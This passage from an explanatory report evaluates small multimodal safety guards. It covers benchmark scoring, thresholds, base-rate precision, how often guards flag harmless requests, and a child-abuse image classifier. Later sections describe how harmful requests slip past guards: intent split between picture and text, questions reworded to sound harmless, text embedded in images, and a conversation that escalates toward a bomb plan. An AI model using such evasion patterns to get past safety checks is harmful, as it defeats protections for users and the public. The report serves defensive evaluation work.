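| GuardReasoner-Omni (7 billion) | 85.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 77.7 |
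| MultiGuard | 83.5 | 96.3 | 26.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (general, 3 billion) | 80.3 | 34.5 | 12.2 | 32.3 |

MultiGuard's geometric mean is 59.7, compared with an ordinary average of 68.7, because multiplying the scores lets one very low score pull down the result. A guard that flagged everything would have a high safety score but a combined score of zero. The combined score is therefore an improvement on tests that use only unsafe examples, where the same guard would rank first. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which is unusable as a guard, scores higher than OmniGuard on safety alone.

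The formula also gives the three scores equal weight, which may not match an operator's priorities. OmniGuard ranks above GuardReasoner-Omni even though its safety score is 18 points lower. That order may be right for a children's homework helper with a strict second check behind it, but probably not for a system where one missed request could do serious damage. The scores also average over text, sound and video, so they are only a rough guide to how a guard handles pictures.

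### Whose labels?

F1 scores measure agreement with a dataset's labels, which may be wrong, and the definition of unsafe content varies between datasets. Wang, Chen and colleagues found missing and conflicting labels in their 37 sources, so they had several language models relabel part of the data. They accepted a label if enough models agreed on it, for example two of four, and people then corrected items with low agreement.

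*SafeAtlas-VL* uses the disagreement between guards to sort training data. Its 1.5 million training examples cover pictures, requests and replies. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran three existing guards on the requests and replies: Llama Guard 4, GuardReasoner-VL and the text-only Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard classifies text as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and the other two use only "safe" or "unsafe", which gives 12 possible combinations. The team sorted these into five levels, from "safe core", where all three guards label the text safe, through "boundary uncertain", to "unsafe core".

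To check the order, they applied the levels to items already labelled in BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL. The share of requests labelled unsafe rose steadily from 2.7% at the lowest level to 55.8% in the middle and 96.5% at the top. People who compared pairs of items from different levels mostly agreed with the order, picking the lower-level item as riskier in about 11% of pairs.

Agreement on the exact level was much lower. On 600 items, the original labels matched the most common human judgment only 52.5% of the time, although 83.8% were within one level of it. The predictions of the 8-billion-parameter SafeAtlas Guard matched human judgment more often than the labels it had learned from did, with 59.8% matching exactly and 91.7% within one level. So when a prediction differs from the label in a test built this way, the prediction may well be right but still count as an error.

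The middle level also causes a problem when a test allows only "safe" or "unsafe" as answers. SafeAtlas-Bench, the team's 5,000-item test, counts "boundary uncertain" requests as unsafe, and they make up a third of the requests it counts that way. But only a little over half of such requests are unsafe by the standards of BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL. A guard that followed those two standards perfectly would therefore score badly on the "boundary uncertain" requests.

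SafeAtlas Guard scores 95.4% on the requests in SafeAtlas-Bench, compared with 86.1% for GuardReasoner-VL and 61.1% for Llama Guard 4. The same three judges, using the same rules, labelled both its training data and the benchmark, so this score mostly shows that it learned their labelling well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues leave this test out of their averages, and they did not train the guard on any other benchmark's training set. Its 79.7% in the earlier table is therefore a better guide to performance on unfamiliar material than SingGuard's 90.9%, though the tests differ too much to compare the two guards directly.

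### Moving the threshold

SafeAtlas Guard's results depend on one more choice. The guard estimates a probability for each of the five levels, takes the average level they imply, and rescales it to run from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (average level − 1) / 4

In an invented example, the guard gives an item probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, from the safest level to the least safe. The average level is 2.1 and the score is 27.5. The most likely level is still "safe core", so it is unclear whether the guard should flag the item.

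The answer depends on the benchmark. Hugging Face's *SafeAtlas-Guard-4B*, the model card for the 4-billion-parameter version, lists a separate cut-off for each of 11 tests:

| Test | Cut-off | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, requests | 15 | 95.5% |
| HarmBench, text requests | 15 | 99.1% |
| LlavaGuard, images | 20 | 69.7% |
| BeaverTails-V, replies | 25 | 79.0% |
| SPA-VL, requests | 35 | 80.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation, text requests | 75 | 74.7% |

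The item with a score of 27.5 would count as unsafe on the first four of these and safe on the last two. Wang, Zhu and colleagues chose the cut-offs using each benchmark's validation set where one existed and their own otherwise, without looking at the test answers. Still, this adapts the guard to each test in a way that wouldn't be possible on unlabelled traffic.

A hypothetical guard shows how much this can matter. It is run on two tests of 1,000 items each. Test A has 900 unsafe items and test B has 100. The guard behaves identically on both, and lowering its threshold changes the share of items it flags as follows.

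| Threshold | Unsafe items flagged | Safe items flagged | F1 on test A | F1 on test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60% | 2% | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 50 | 80% | 10% | 88.3% | 59.3% |
| 15 | 95% | 30% | 95.8% | 40.9% |

Almost everything in test A is unsafe, so false alarms hardly affect the score and the lowest threshold scores best. On test B, the same threshold produces 270 false alarms and 95 correct flags. Choosing the best threshold for each test, instead of using 50 on both, raises the average score from 73.8% to 81.6% without any change to the guard.

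The real cut-offs are consistent with this. HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, has a cut-off of 15. OpenAI Moderation, where only 39% of items are unsafe according to *Omni-UBench*, has a cut-off of 75. The share of unsafe items can't be the only influence, since VLGuard also contains both safe and unsafe items and has a cut-off of 15. The strictness of the labels presumably matters too.

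This makes the 4.1-point lead of the largest SafeAtlas Guard over the best rival that has a full set of results harder to interpret. Guards that return only "safe" or "unsafe", such as Llama Guard 4, have no cut-off to tune unless someone extracts a score from them. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because in Wang, Zhu and colleagues' ablation the largest improvement came from training on five levels instead of two. But they report no results with the same cut-off for every test, which would show how much of the lead comes from tuning.

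Mistral instead used a threshold of 0.5 for *Shieldstral* on every benchmark, so its scores are closer to what an operator would get without tuning. *PGuard* also keeps its thresholds fixed across benchmarks, but it has separate ones for requests and replies, for text and images, and for each of 29 categories. In the EMA-attention variant for the 9-billion-parameter model, the threshold for dangerous weapons is 74% for a text request and 11% for a request with an image. If the market stall request, with its photograph, scored 40% for weapons, the guard would flag it but would let through a text-only request with the same score.

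Unsafe items are far rarer in ordinary traffic than in any of these tests, so a suitable threshold will probably be higher than most of those above.

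## What happens to these scores in real traffic?

In ordinary traffic, perhaps one request in a thousand or one in ten thousand is harmful. At that rate, most of a guard's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are no higher than on benchmarks.

### The base-rate problem

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. A guard correctly flags a share of the traffic equal to prevalence × recall, and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

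precision = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That is 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A guard with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 900 of the harmful requests and 99,990 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 900 / 100,890, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would have to check about 112 flagged requests, on average, to find a harmful one.

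The table shows how the same guard performs as harmful requests become rarer. The last column is for a guard that wrongly flags a tenth as many harmless requests.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision, 1% false positive rate | F1, 1% false positive rate | Precision, 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 62.3% | 90.1% |
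| 0.1% | 8.3% | 15.1% | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 8.3% |

An F1 of 94% on a balanced test is therefore compatible with an F1 below 2% in use.

Half the flags are correct when the guard wrongly flags exactly as many requests as it rightly flags. Setting the two shares equal and solving for the false positive rate gives:

false positive rate = prevalence × recall / (1 − prevalence) = 0.0001 × 0.9 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.009%

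That is one mistake in about 11,000 harmless requests. Better recall would hardly improve precision, since a guard that caught all 1,000 harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate would still have a precision of only 1%. Nearly all the improvement has to come from lowering the false positive rate, which usually means raising the threshold and losing recall. Na's text guard caught less than half of harmful items even at a false positive rate of 1%, which is over a hundred times the rate needed here.

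Small test sets can't show whether a guard meets this standard. By a common rule of thumb, if a guard flags none of n harmless items, we can be 95% confident that its actual false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.009% would therefore take about 33,000 harmless items with no false flags, while VLGuard's test set has 1,000 items in total.

The calculation also assumes that recall is the same in traffic as on the test, and it may not be. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives results for two modes of an image generator on the same adversarial prompts. In the standard mode, the check on finished images caught 87.3% of the 685 forbidden pictures. In the thinking mode, which turns many bad requests into acceptable pictures, it caught 76.9% of 464. The forbidden pictures that remain in thinking mode are probably harder to recognize. The card reports no rate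 of wrongful blocks, so readers can't calculate precision from it even if they know the prevalence.

### How often guards flag ordinary requests

Alibaba's team measured how often several guards flagged requests that are supposed to be harmless. The table shows these flag rates alongside the guards' benchmark scores, both from *PGuard*. Alpaca is a set of instructions that a language model wrote, while WildChat contains real people's conversations with ChatGPT. All the guards in the table were tested on text.

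| Guard | Average F1 on requests | Alpaca requests flagged | WildChat requests flagged | WildChat answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 81.0% | 0.62% | 5.47% | 1.43% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 83.4% | 0.39% | 9.95% | 1.94% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 83.3% | 0.24% | 10.32% | 4.16% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 81.4% | 0.43% | 13.02% | 3.94% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 82.9% | 0.55% | 14.98% | 10.42% |
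| PGuard, EMA-attention (on a 9B model) | 83.6% | 0.37% | 7.14% | 5.16% |

The separate guards flagged real people's requests from WildChat 9 to 43 times as often as the tidy Alpaca instructions. Not every flag is an error, because some WildChat users did ask for harmful things, though Alibaba's team calls both sets benign. The team also ran the two Qwen3Guard models in strict mode, which raises their flag rates by counting "controversial" content as unsafe.

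PolyGuard flagged 14.98% of the WildChat requests and WildGuard flagged 5.47%. They therefore disagreed on at least 9.5% of the requests, and under any single policy one of them must be wrong on each of those. Their average F1 scores differ by less than two points, so an operator who chose between them on benchmark results wouldn't know that PolyGuard flags almost three times as many requests as WildGuard.

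The share of WildGuard's flags that are correct depends on how much the policy forbids. WildGuard flags 5.47% of WildChat requests. Suppose 3% of requests break a broad policy covering sexual content, insults and much else, and WildGuard catches 90% of those. Then it correctly flags 2.7% of all requests, and its precision is about 49%, which may be tolerable. If the policy covers only help with mass-casualty weapons, nearly every flag at that rate would be a mistake.

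All five separate guards flagged fewer answers than requests. A chatbot often refuses a bad request or answers a doubtful one harmlessly, which leaves less for a guard to flag. This is another reason to check answers, although PolyGuard still flagged a tenth of them.

In Alibaba's tests, the guards flagged at most 1.2% of ordinary requests with images. Llama Guard 4 averaged 0.47% over three datasets, LlavaGuard 0.99%, and the PGuard variants between 0.11% and 0.60%. Llama Guard 4's rate ranged from 0.01% on LLaVA-Instruct to 0.74% on ShareGPT4V, though both datasets consist of everyday pictures with questions or instructions. In the example with 10 million requests a day, 0.01% is close to the rate at which half the flags would be correct. A rate of 0.74% would produce about 74,000 false flags a day.

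The figures for the third dataset, MMStar, are all multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests a sample of about 300 items. Llama Guard 4's 0.67% would then mean two flagged requests.

I would expect higher rates in a real product.

Researchers built all three datasets to train or test image understanding, so they resemble Alpaca more than WildChat. Alibaba's comparison has no image set from real users. A guard can also have a low flag rate because it rarely flags anything. Llama Guard 4, for example, missed most of the unsafe scenes in VLSBench.

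### Who gets blocked by mistake

False flags affect some users more than others. XSTest and OR-Bench are collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. PGuard's three variants on the 9-billion-parameter model flagged about 0.5% of Alpaca requests, but 14% to 16% of the harmless requests in XSTest. People whose work or interests touch on sensitive subjects, such as nurses, security researchers and crime novelists, would therefore have harmless requests flagged far more often than the overall rate.

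Which guard over-blocks more also depends on the collection. WildGuard wrongly flagged 1.07% of XSTest requests and 8.64% of OR-Bench requests, while YuFeng-XGuard flagged 7.65% and 0.30%. An operator learns more from harmless requests from their own users, especially ones that led to complaints.

### A classifier in production

*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced OpenAI's November 2026 release of a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, free to approved organizations. Harmful images are rare in this setting, and missed images and false alarms are both serious. Unlike the general guards above, the classifier covers only one category, but it is one of the few image filters with published results from real uploads.

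According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. The second result follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% of the flags raises precision by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

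If the new classifier found as many abusive images with 52% as many flags, at least 48% of the old tool's flags must have been wrong. The true share could be much higher. For example, if the old tool was right in 100 of every 1,000 flags, the new one would be right in 100 of 520. False flags would fall from 900 to 420, but about four in five flags would still be wrong.

"Roughly the same number" doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed. Misses are hard to count in real traffic. In the example with 10 million requests, the guard lets through 9.9 million, of which 100 are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 unflagged requests to find one harmful one.

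Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives one result from each:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | one in four flagged cases led to a ban | how often a flag led to action |
| SafetyKit | the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | recall on one type of image |

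The result from fal is impressive if abusive images are as rare there as in the worked example. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and a recall of 90%, a precision of 72% requires a false positive rate of about 0.0035%. If the prevalence were 1 in 1,000, a rate of 0.035% would be enough. The figure from invideo AI is a less direct guide to precision, because a company may choose not to ban someone even when the flag was right.

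ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model card explains why precision in real traffic can be very different from precision on a test set. The card also reports weaker performance on some groups, including the youngest children and some racial groups (discussed in a later section). ROOST, which makes free safety software, worked with OpenAI on the release, so its praise for the card is not independent. In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks.

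### From score to reviewer

The classifier estimates how likely an image is to show abuse, and people are meant to decide what to do next. To get access, an organization must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting hotline. ROOST's software, Coop, puts flagged images in a queue for trained reviewers, records their decisions and sends the reports.

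Hash matching first compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It can't recognize new images, so the classifier has to detect those. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with an earlier classifier from the child-safety organization Thorn, in which experts reviewed material only after a classifier had flagged it.

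The threshold therefore determines how much work the reviewers have. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each item for six hours a day gets through 720 items. The guard in the worked example raises 100,890 flags a day, which would require about 140 reviewers. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.009%, it would raise 1,800 flags, which three reviewers could handle. With abuse images, fewer false flags also mean that reviewers see fewer of users' private pictures unnecessarily, and that fewer people are needed for distressing work.

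An operator with a fixed number of reviewers can set the threshold according to how many items they can check. If the team can check 2,000 items a day, the operator picks a threshold that about 2,000 items a day will exceed, and the reviewers start with the highest scores. This works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, as long as harmful items tend to score higher than harmless ones. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes a Google service that similarly gives higher review priority to images more likely to show abuse.

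Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that organizations need published accuracy figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to involve people. Those figures are a starting point, because precision will differ between an organization whose users upload mostly family photographs and one that hosts an image generator. Each can measure its own precision only by reviewing the content its filter flags.

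### Weighing a missed harm against a wrongful block

Suppose an item has probability P of being harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of P × the cost of a missed harm, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × the cost of a wrongful block. Blocking is the better choice when:

P > cost of a wrongful block / (cost of a wrongful block + cost of a missed harm)

If a missed harm is as bad as 100 wrongful blocks, the operator should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If a missed harm is as bad as one wrongful block, the cut-off is 50%.

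P is the probability that a scored item in the operator's own traffic is harmful, which can be far below the guard's score. If the guard is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the items are harmful, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the item is harmful. In traffic where only 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.04%.

The next table applies this to the service with 10 million requests a day. The recall at each threshold is invented. The last three columns show the total weight of the errors, in units of one wrongful block, and the lowest value in each column marks the best threshold.

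| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harms missed | Wrongful blocks | Cost if a miss equals 10 blocks | Cost if it equals 100 | Cost if it equals 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| High | 45% | 0.009% | 550 | 900 | 6,400 | 55,900 | 550,900 |
| Medium | 70% | 0.1% | 300 | 9,999 | 12,999 | 39,999 | 309,999 |
| Low | 90% | 1% | 100 | 99,990 | 100,990 | 109,990 | 199,990 |

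The low threshold is worth using only when a missed harm is very serious. Moving from the medium to the low threshold catches 200 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 89,991 more harmless ones, or about 450 for each extra catch. If a missed harm is only as bad as 100 wrongful blocks, the low threshold is worse than having no guard.

The harm from a wrongful flag depends on what follows it. In its developer documentation, OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending the request for review or acting against the account. Wrongly blocking a picture of a lamp wastes a few seconds and annoys the user. A false report of child abuse to the authorities could do lasting damage to an innocent person, but missing a real abuse image could leave a child in danger. Because both of these harms are serious, there is a case for a low threshold for review and a much higher standard of proof for a ban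 or report.

Newsroom America reports that when a user tries to find abuse material in ChatGPT, OpenAI issues a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI's 2025 policy was stricter for uploads of abuse material, with an immediate ban and a report.

Thresholds tuned for benchmark accuracy don't reflect these harms. In *PGuard*'s EMA-attention variant for the 9-billion-parameter model, a text request needs a score of 63% to count as child abuse or exploitation, but only 11% to count as unauthorized legal advice. The difference may just correct for the detector scoring some categories higher than others. An operator who weighed the harms would still want to check how many cases of each kind the two thresholds let through.

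## What do small guards miss in pictures?

Small guards recognize harm less reliably in pictures than in text, partly because they misperceive pictures. They can also miss joint harm, which arises from the picture and text in combination, even when they perceive both correctly.

### Weaker evidence from images

Na found that ResponseGuard's average precision fell from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on items with images, so about a third of its flags on those items were false alarms. Recall fell less, from 87.1% to 81.9%. Na thinks the guard applies the rules well enough but flags too much because of uncertainty about what the picture shows. A different mix of safe and unsafe items could also explain some of the drop in precision.

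ResponseGuard was also less confident about images, averaging 0.835 compared with 0.895 for text. Na then set aside the half of all items on which ResponseGuard was least confident. Its error rate on the rest was 8.4% for images and 4.1% for text, so even its more confident verdicts were wrong about twice as often on images.

The reasoning guard, GuardReasoner-VL, seems to have similar trouble. Na measured its attention, the weights that determine how much each position in the sequence draws on the others, as it gave its verdict. Image tokens received about 6% of the total weight, while an even spread would have given them 47%. Na notes that this doesn't prove the guard ignores the picture. It has already written its reasoning by then, so it may be relying on its own description of the picture, which would be a problem whenever that description is wrong.

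Na also tested how well the guard's internal vectors at the verdict separate harmful items from harmless ones. A simple classifier that scored the vectors along a single direction reached an AUC of 90.9% on text but only 75.0% on images. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

Na attributes these misses to the vision encoder, which both guards keep frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the rest of the guard is trained. If the encoder produces nearly identical vectors for a toy gun and a real one, the language model has little chance of telling them apart. Na did not test this by unfreezing the encoder. Adding a trainable path for visual information did not improve the overall results, which Na takes as a sign that the guard needs a stronger encoder. But the result could also have another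 cause, such as too few training images. Images alone made up only a tenth of the examples both guards trained on.

Llama Guard 3 Vision scored an F1 of 0.48 out of 100 on harmful images, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model without guard training, scored 48.66. The guard's results varied widely by category in *SingGuard*'s tests on images without text, where its F1 was 82.8% for pornography, 18.8% for violence and 0.25% for weapons. Some of the low scores may reflect differences between the test's rules and the guard's, because a photograph of a gun breaks few chatbot policies by itself. Even so, an operator who wants to filter images without text needs a different guard.

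### When two harmless parts are risky together

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a medicine bottle and asks how much to take, or how much to give a toddler. Each photograph and each question is harmless alone, and only one combination is risky:

| | "How much should I take?" | "How much should I give my toddler?" |
|---|---|---|
| Children's syrup | harmless | harmless |
| Strong adult tablets | harmless | risky |

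A simple guard might score the picture and the text separately and use the higher score. To pass an adult's question about the tablets, it must score the picture of the tablets below the threshold. To pass the toddler question about the syrup, it must score that question below the threshold too. When the toddler question comes with the picture of the tablets, both scores are therefore below the threshold, and the guard passes the risky request. Whatever scores it assigns, such a guard must either miss the risky request or block a harmless one.

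Adding the scores would work here. If the tablets and the toddler question each score 0.4 and the other two items each score 0.1, the risky combination totals 0.8 and no other combination totals more than 0.5.

But adding a score for the picture to a score for the text fails when the risk depends on how the two match. For example, a guard might see a photograph of a peanut bar or a cheese sandwich, with a question asking whether the food is suitable for a guest with a peanut allergy or for one with a milk allergy. The peanut bar is risky for the first guest and the cheese sandwich for the second, while the other two pairs are harmless. Each photograph and each question appears in one risky pair and one harmless pair, so the scores of the two risky pairs add up to the same total as those of the two harmless pairs. The risky pairs therefore can't both score above a threshold that both harmless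 pairs score below.

Most multimodal guards process the picture and the text in one sequence, so they can in principle learn to recognize pairs that are harmful only in combination, but they need suitable training examples. Shieldstral's training data label a pair as unsafe only if the picture or the text is unsafe on its own, which teaches the guard much the same rule as scoring the two separately and taking the higher score.

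### Tests that require looking at the picture

Many older benchmarks can't reveal this weakness because their questions already reveal what is dangerous in the picture. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama Guard 3 Vision on items from four datasets, with and without the pictures. On one of them, VLSafe, it judged 91.35% of the image-text pairs harmful, and in 91.08% of cases it also judged the text alone harmful. The gap between the two figures was below one percentage point on all four datasets. Llama Guard 3 Vision judges pictures poorly, which could explain the small gap, but the gap was still at most five points when the test was repeated with GPT-4o.

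A model can do well on some image safety benchmarks without using the pictures. Hu and colleagues used text alone to train a small chatbot, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, to refuse harmful requests. Its rate of safe responses on VLSafe rose from 25.3% to 99.6%. On their own benchmark, VLSBench, the text-trained model reached only 14.0%, while the best version trained with images reached 35.5%.

To build VLSBench, Hu and colleagues had language models write harmful questions about risky scenes, then had GPT-4o reword the questions to sound harmless without the picture. They paired the questions with generated or existing pictures and removed pairs that were mismatched or safe. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, responded safely (with a refusal or a warning) to 21.4% and 49.8% of the remaining pairs, respectively.

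VLSBench only partly tests joint harm. Many of its pictures show something alarming on their own, such as drugs, guns or violence. Hu and colleagues argue that the pictures alone are not clearly harmful because two detectors for explicit images flagged none of them. But such detectors mainly look for sexual content. Because the benchmark has no safe pairs, a guard could do well by flagging every picture that contains a gun or a syringe.

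MSSBench, from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), tests the same question with a safe picture and an unsafe one. For example, a question about lighting a fire could come with a photograph of a stone fire pit or of a dry forest. The benchmark has 1,960 pairs of text and picture, half of them safe, covering chat and instructions to household robots. A chatbot that always helps or always refuses would score 50%.

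Small general models score barely above that. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on the chat questions. The Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters scored between 52.3% and 53.5%, and Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion, scored 52.5%. On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful text requests, the same models responded safely 90.5% to 99.6% of the time. Although these models are chatbots rather than guards, they are about the same size as small guards, and developers often build guards from models like them.

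Safety training helped somewhat on MSSBench. When Ma and colleagues added a trained safety module to the 9-billion-parameter model and kept it on all the time, the model's score rose to 66.1%. The model's score on XSTest, which also penalizes needless refusals, fell from 90.5% to 81.3%, probably because it refused more harmless requests.

MSSBench's automatic grading may make the models look worse than they are. *Think in Safety* (2025) found that it marked some helpful answers to safe questions as wrong because they also mentioned a risk, such as one that recommended a heavy-duty drill but also stressed safety. The paper used three human annotators per answer instead.

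Perception accounts for some of the remaining errors. Models do better on MSSBench when they also receive accurate captions, according to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025). But a model can have the relevant facts in words and still not connect them to the question. When Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures with captions in a sample of 200 VLSBench items, Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of safe responses rose from 16.0% to 22.5%, while InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 17.0% to 11.5%.

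### Text inside the picture

Harm can also come from words that are part of the image. An ordinary school photograph can become bullying when someone writes an insult across it. To detect this, the guard has to read the words and identify whom they refer to. Llama Guard 4 is fairly good at detecting forbidden requests printed as pictures, but in those cases the words are harmful on their own.

*SingGuard* reports a similar difficulty with hateful memes, which require reading the text, understanding the scene and knowing which groups the meme refers to. The guards it compares had F1 scores ranging from 65.0% for Llama Guard 3 Vision to 86.8% for GuardReasoner-VL. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google explicitly excludes harm that arises from text and picture together within one image from the scope of ShieldGemma 2, its 4-billion-parameter image guard.

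Panchal's team at Vartit Technology extracts the words from a picture with a separate text-recognition program. A small image classifier and an object detector first screen the picture in 11.7 milliseconds. If they flag it, or if it contains text, a 7-billion-parameter language model receives the extracted words and a list of detected objects. The full process takes about 120 milliseconds. The language model never processes the picture, which saves time but means it can't use visual details missing from the list.

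The company tested the system on 44 images with sexual themes in which the text mainly determines whether the image is safe. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| System | Unsafe images caught, of 25 | Harmless images flagged, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 25 | 8 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 21 | 14 |
| LlavaGuard | 14 | 7 |

The result makes a dedicated text reader seem worth trying, but the evidence is weak. KidsNanny caught all 25 unsafe images, but with so few images, its true miss rate could still be about 12%. It also flagged 8 of the 19 harmless images. The company's own staff chose the images and ran the comparison, which Panchal and colleagues acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

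Some of the figures for ShieldGemma 2 are also inconsistent. Its reported recall of 93.6% on the full set of 1,054 images means it missed 44 unsafe images, but its reported recall of 40% on a subset of 257 images with both text and visual content means it missed 93. A subset can't contain more misses than the whole set, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different setup.

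### Guards trained on joint harm

Newer guards trained on joint cases, where the harm comes from a picture and text together, do much better, which suggests that the weakness is not inherent in small models. The hardest cases in SingGuard-Bench split a harmful intent between a picture and a sentence, and recognizing it can take several steps of inference or specialist knowledge. The benchmark's attack group seems to mix these cases with more conventional disguises, such as words drawn inside a picture, so its scores don't measure joint harm separately.

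The table uses results from *SingGuard*. The VLSBench column is calculated from F1, assuming that all items are unsafe. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | VLSBench items caught | Attack items caught | Harmless items in the attack group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 6% | 68% | 4% |
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | 46% | 37% | 5% |
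| Qwen3-VL (general, 8B) | 61% | 27% | 1% |
| LLaVAShield (7B) | 99% | 98% | 38% |
| SingGuard (2B) | 92% | 92% | 5% |
| SingGuard (8B) | 94% | 92% | 6% |

LLaVAShield's near-perfect recall is less impressive than it looks because it also flags many harmless items. It flagged 38% of the harmless items in the attack group and, by the same calculation, about 68% of the harmless but sensitive items among the benchmark's images without text. A guard that flags two-thirds of such pictures will catch nearly everything on VLSBench.

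SingGuard's result is more convincing because the 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions caught attacks about as often as they caught VLSBench items, and flagged few harmless items. However, Ant Group's team made SingGuard's training examples the same way as the benchmark's split-intent cases. This kind of training doesn't guarantee a good result, since the 4-billion-parameter version caught only 67% of attacks. The smallest version may have done better because the team trained it to imitate the largest one.

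Llama Guard 4 caught 68% of the attacks but only 6% of VLSBench. This may be because many of the attacks contain wording or printed text that gives them away, while VLSBench's questions were reworded to sound harmless. If so, a guard can sometimes score high on the attack group without connecting the picture with the text.

### Is the verdict based on the right evidence?

A guard can also flag a risky combination for the wrong reason. In the medicine example, it might react to the word "toddler" or to any picture of tablets. It would then flag harmless requests as well as the risky one. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tests for this problem in general vision-language models. Its benchmark has 1,181 scenarios and 2,452 variants, most of which change a detail that matters for safety.

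Li and Liu first ask the model to respond normally, then separately ask it to report the relevant evidence in the text and the picture, how the two relate, and what kind of response is appropriate. Finally, they check how its response changes on the variants. GPT-5.4 compares all the outputs with reference answers. In a sample of 200 records, its judgments matched those of human annotators on 92.5% of decisions and 84.3% of the evidence judgments.

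Across eleven models, the response was right and supported by adequate evidence in only 9.8% of cases. In another 29.8%, the response was right but important evidence was missing or wrong, so about three-quarters of these correct responses lacked adequate support.

The models were fairly good at finding evidence in text and pictures separately, with average scores of 71.4 and 71.1 out of 100. They scored only 43.6 on how the two relate, which matters most for joint harm. Larger models did not consistently do better.

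The written reports may not reflect what drives a response, so the variants are a more direct test. Where a change made an unsafe scenario safe, the models responded correctly to both versions only 30.4% to 58.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best, treated 77.9% of the original scenarios as unsafe and, in 74.9% of those cases, correctly treated the changed version as safe. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision did so in 96.4% of such cases, but it had recognized only 37.0% of the original scenarios as unsafe.

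Li and Liu did not test any guard models, so these rates don't apply directly to SingGuard or its rivals. Their method does show a gap in the evidence for those guards. SingGuard's low false positive rate in the attack group shows that it doesn't flag items indiscriminately, but not that it connects the picture with the text. The harmful and harmless items may also differ in style or wording, and a guard could learn to use those differences instead.

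Matched pairs would be a better test. An operator could ask the toddler question once with a photograph of children's syrup and once with a photograph of the adult tablets, keeping the lighting, background and wording the same. The guard would get credit only if it allowed the first and flagged the second. A guard that reacts only to the word "toddler" would fail. The operator would also need to include an adult's question about the tablets to catch a guard that flags every picture of them.

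## What do small guards miss beyond the single picture?

A guard that correctly connects a picture with a question can still miss harm that builds up over a conversation, appears only in a chatbot's reasoning, or requires expert knowledge to recognize. Some guards also don't check pictures for certain kinds of harm, or protect some groups of people less well than others.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

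*LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation that opens with a picture of a home-made bomb and questions about the history of such devices. It then turns to an underground car park and ends with a plan to place a bomb in a crowded shopping-centre garage. The early messages could pass as research. By the time the user's intent is clear, the chatbot has already supplied part of the answer.

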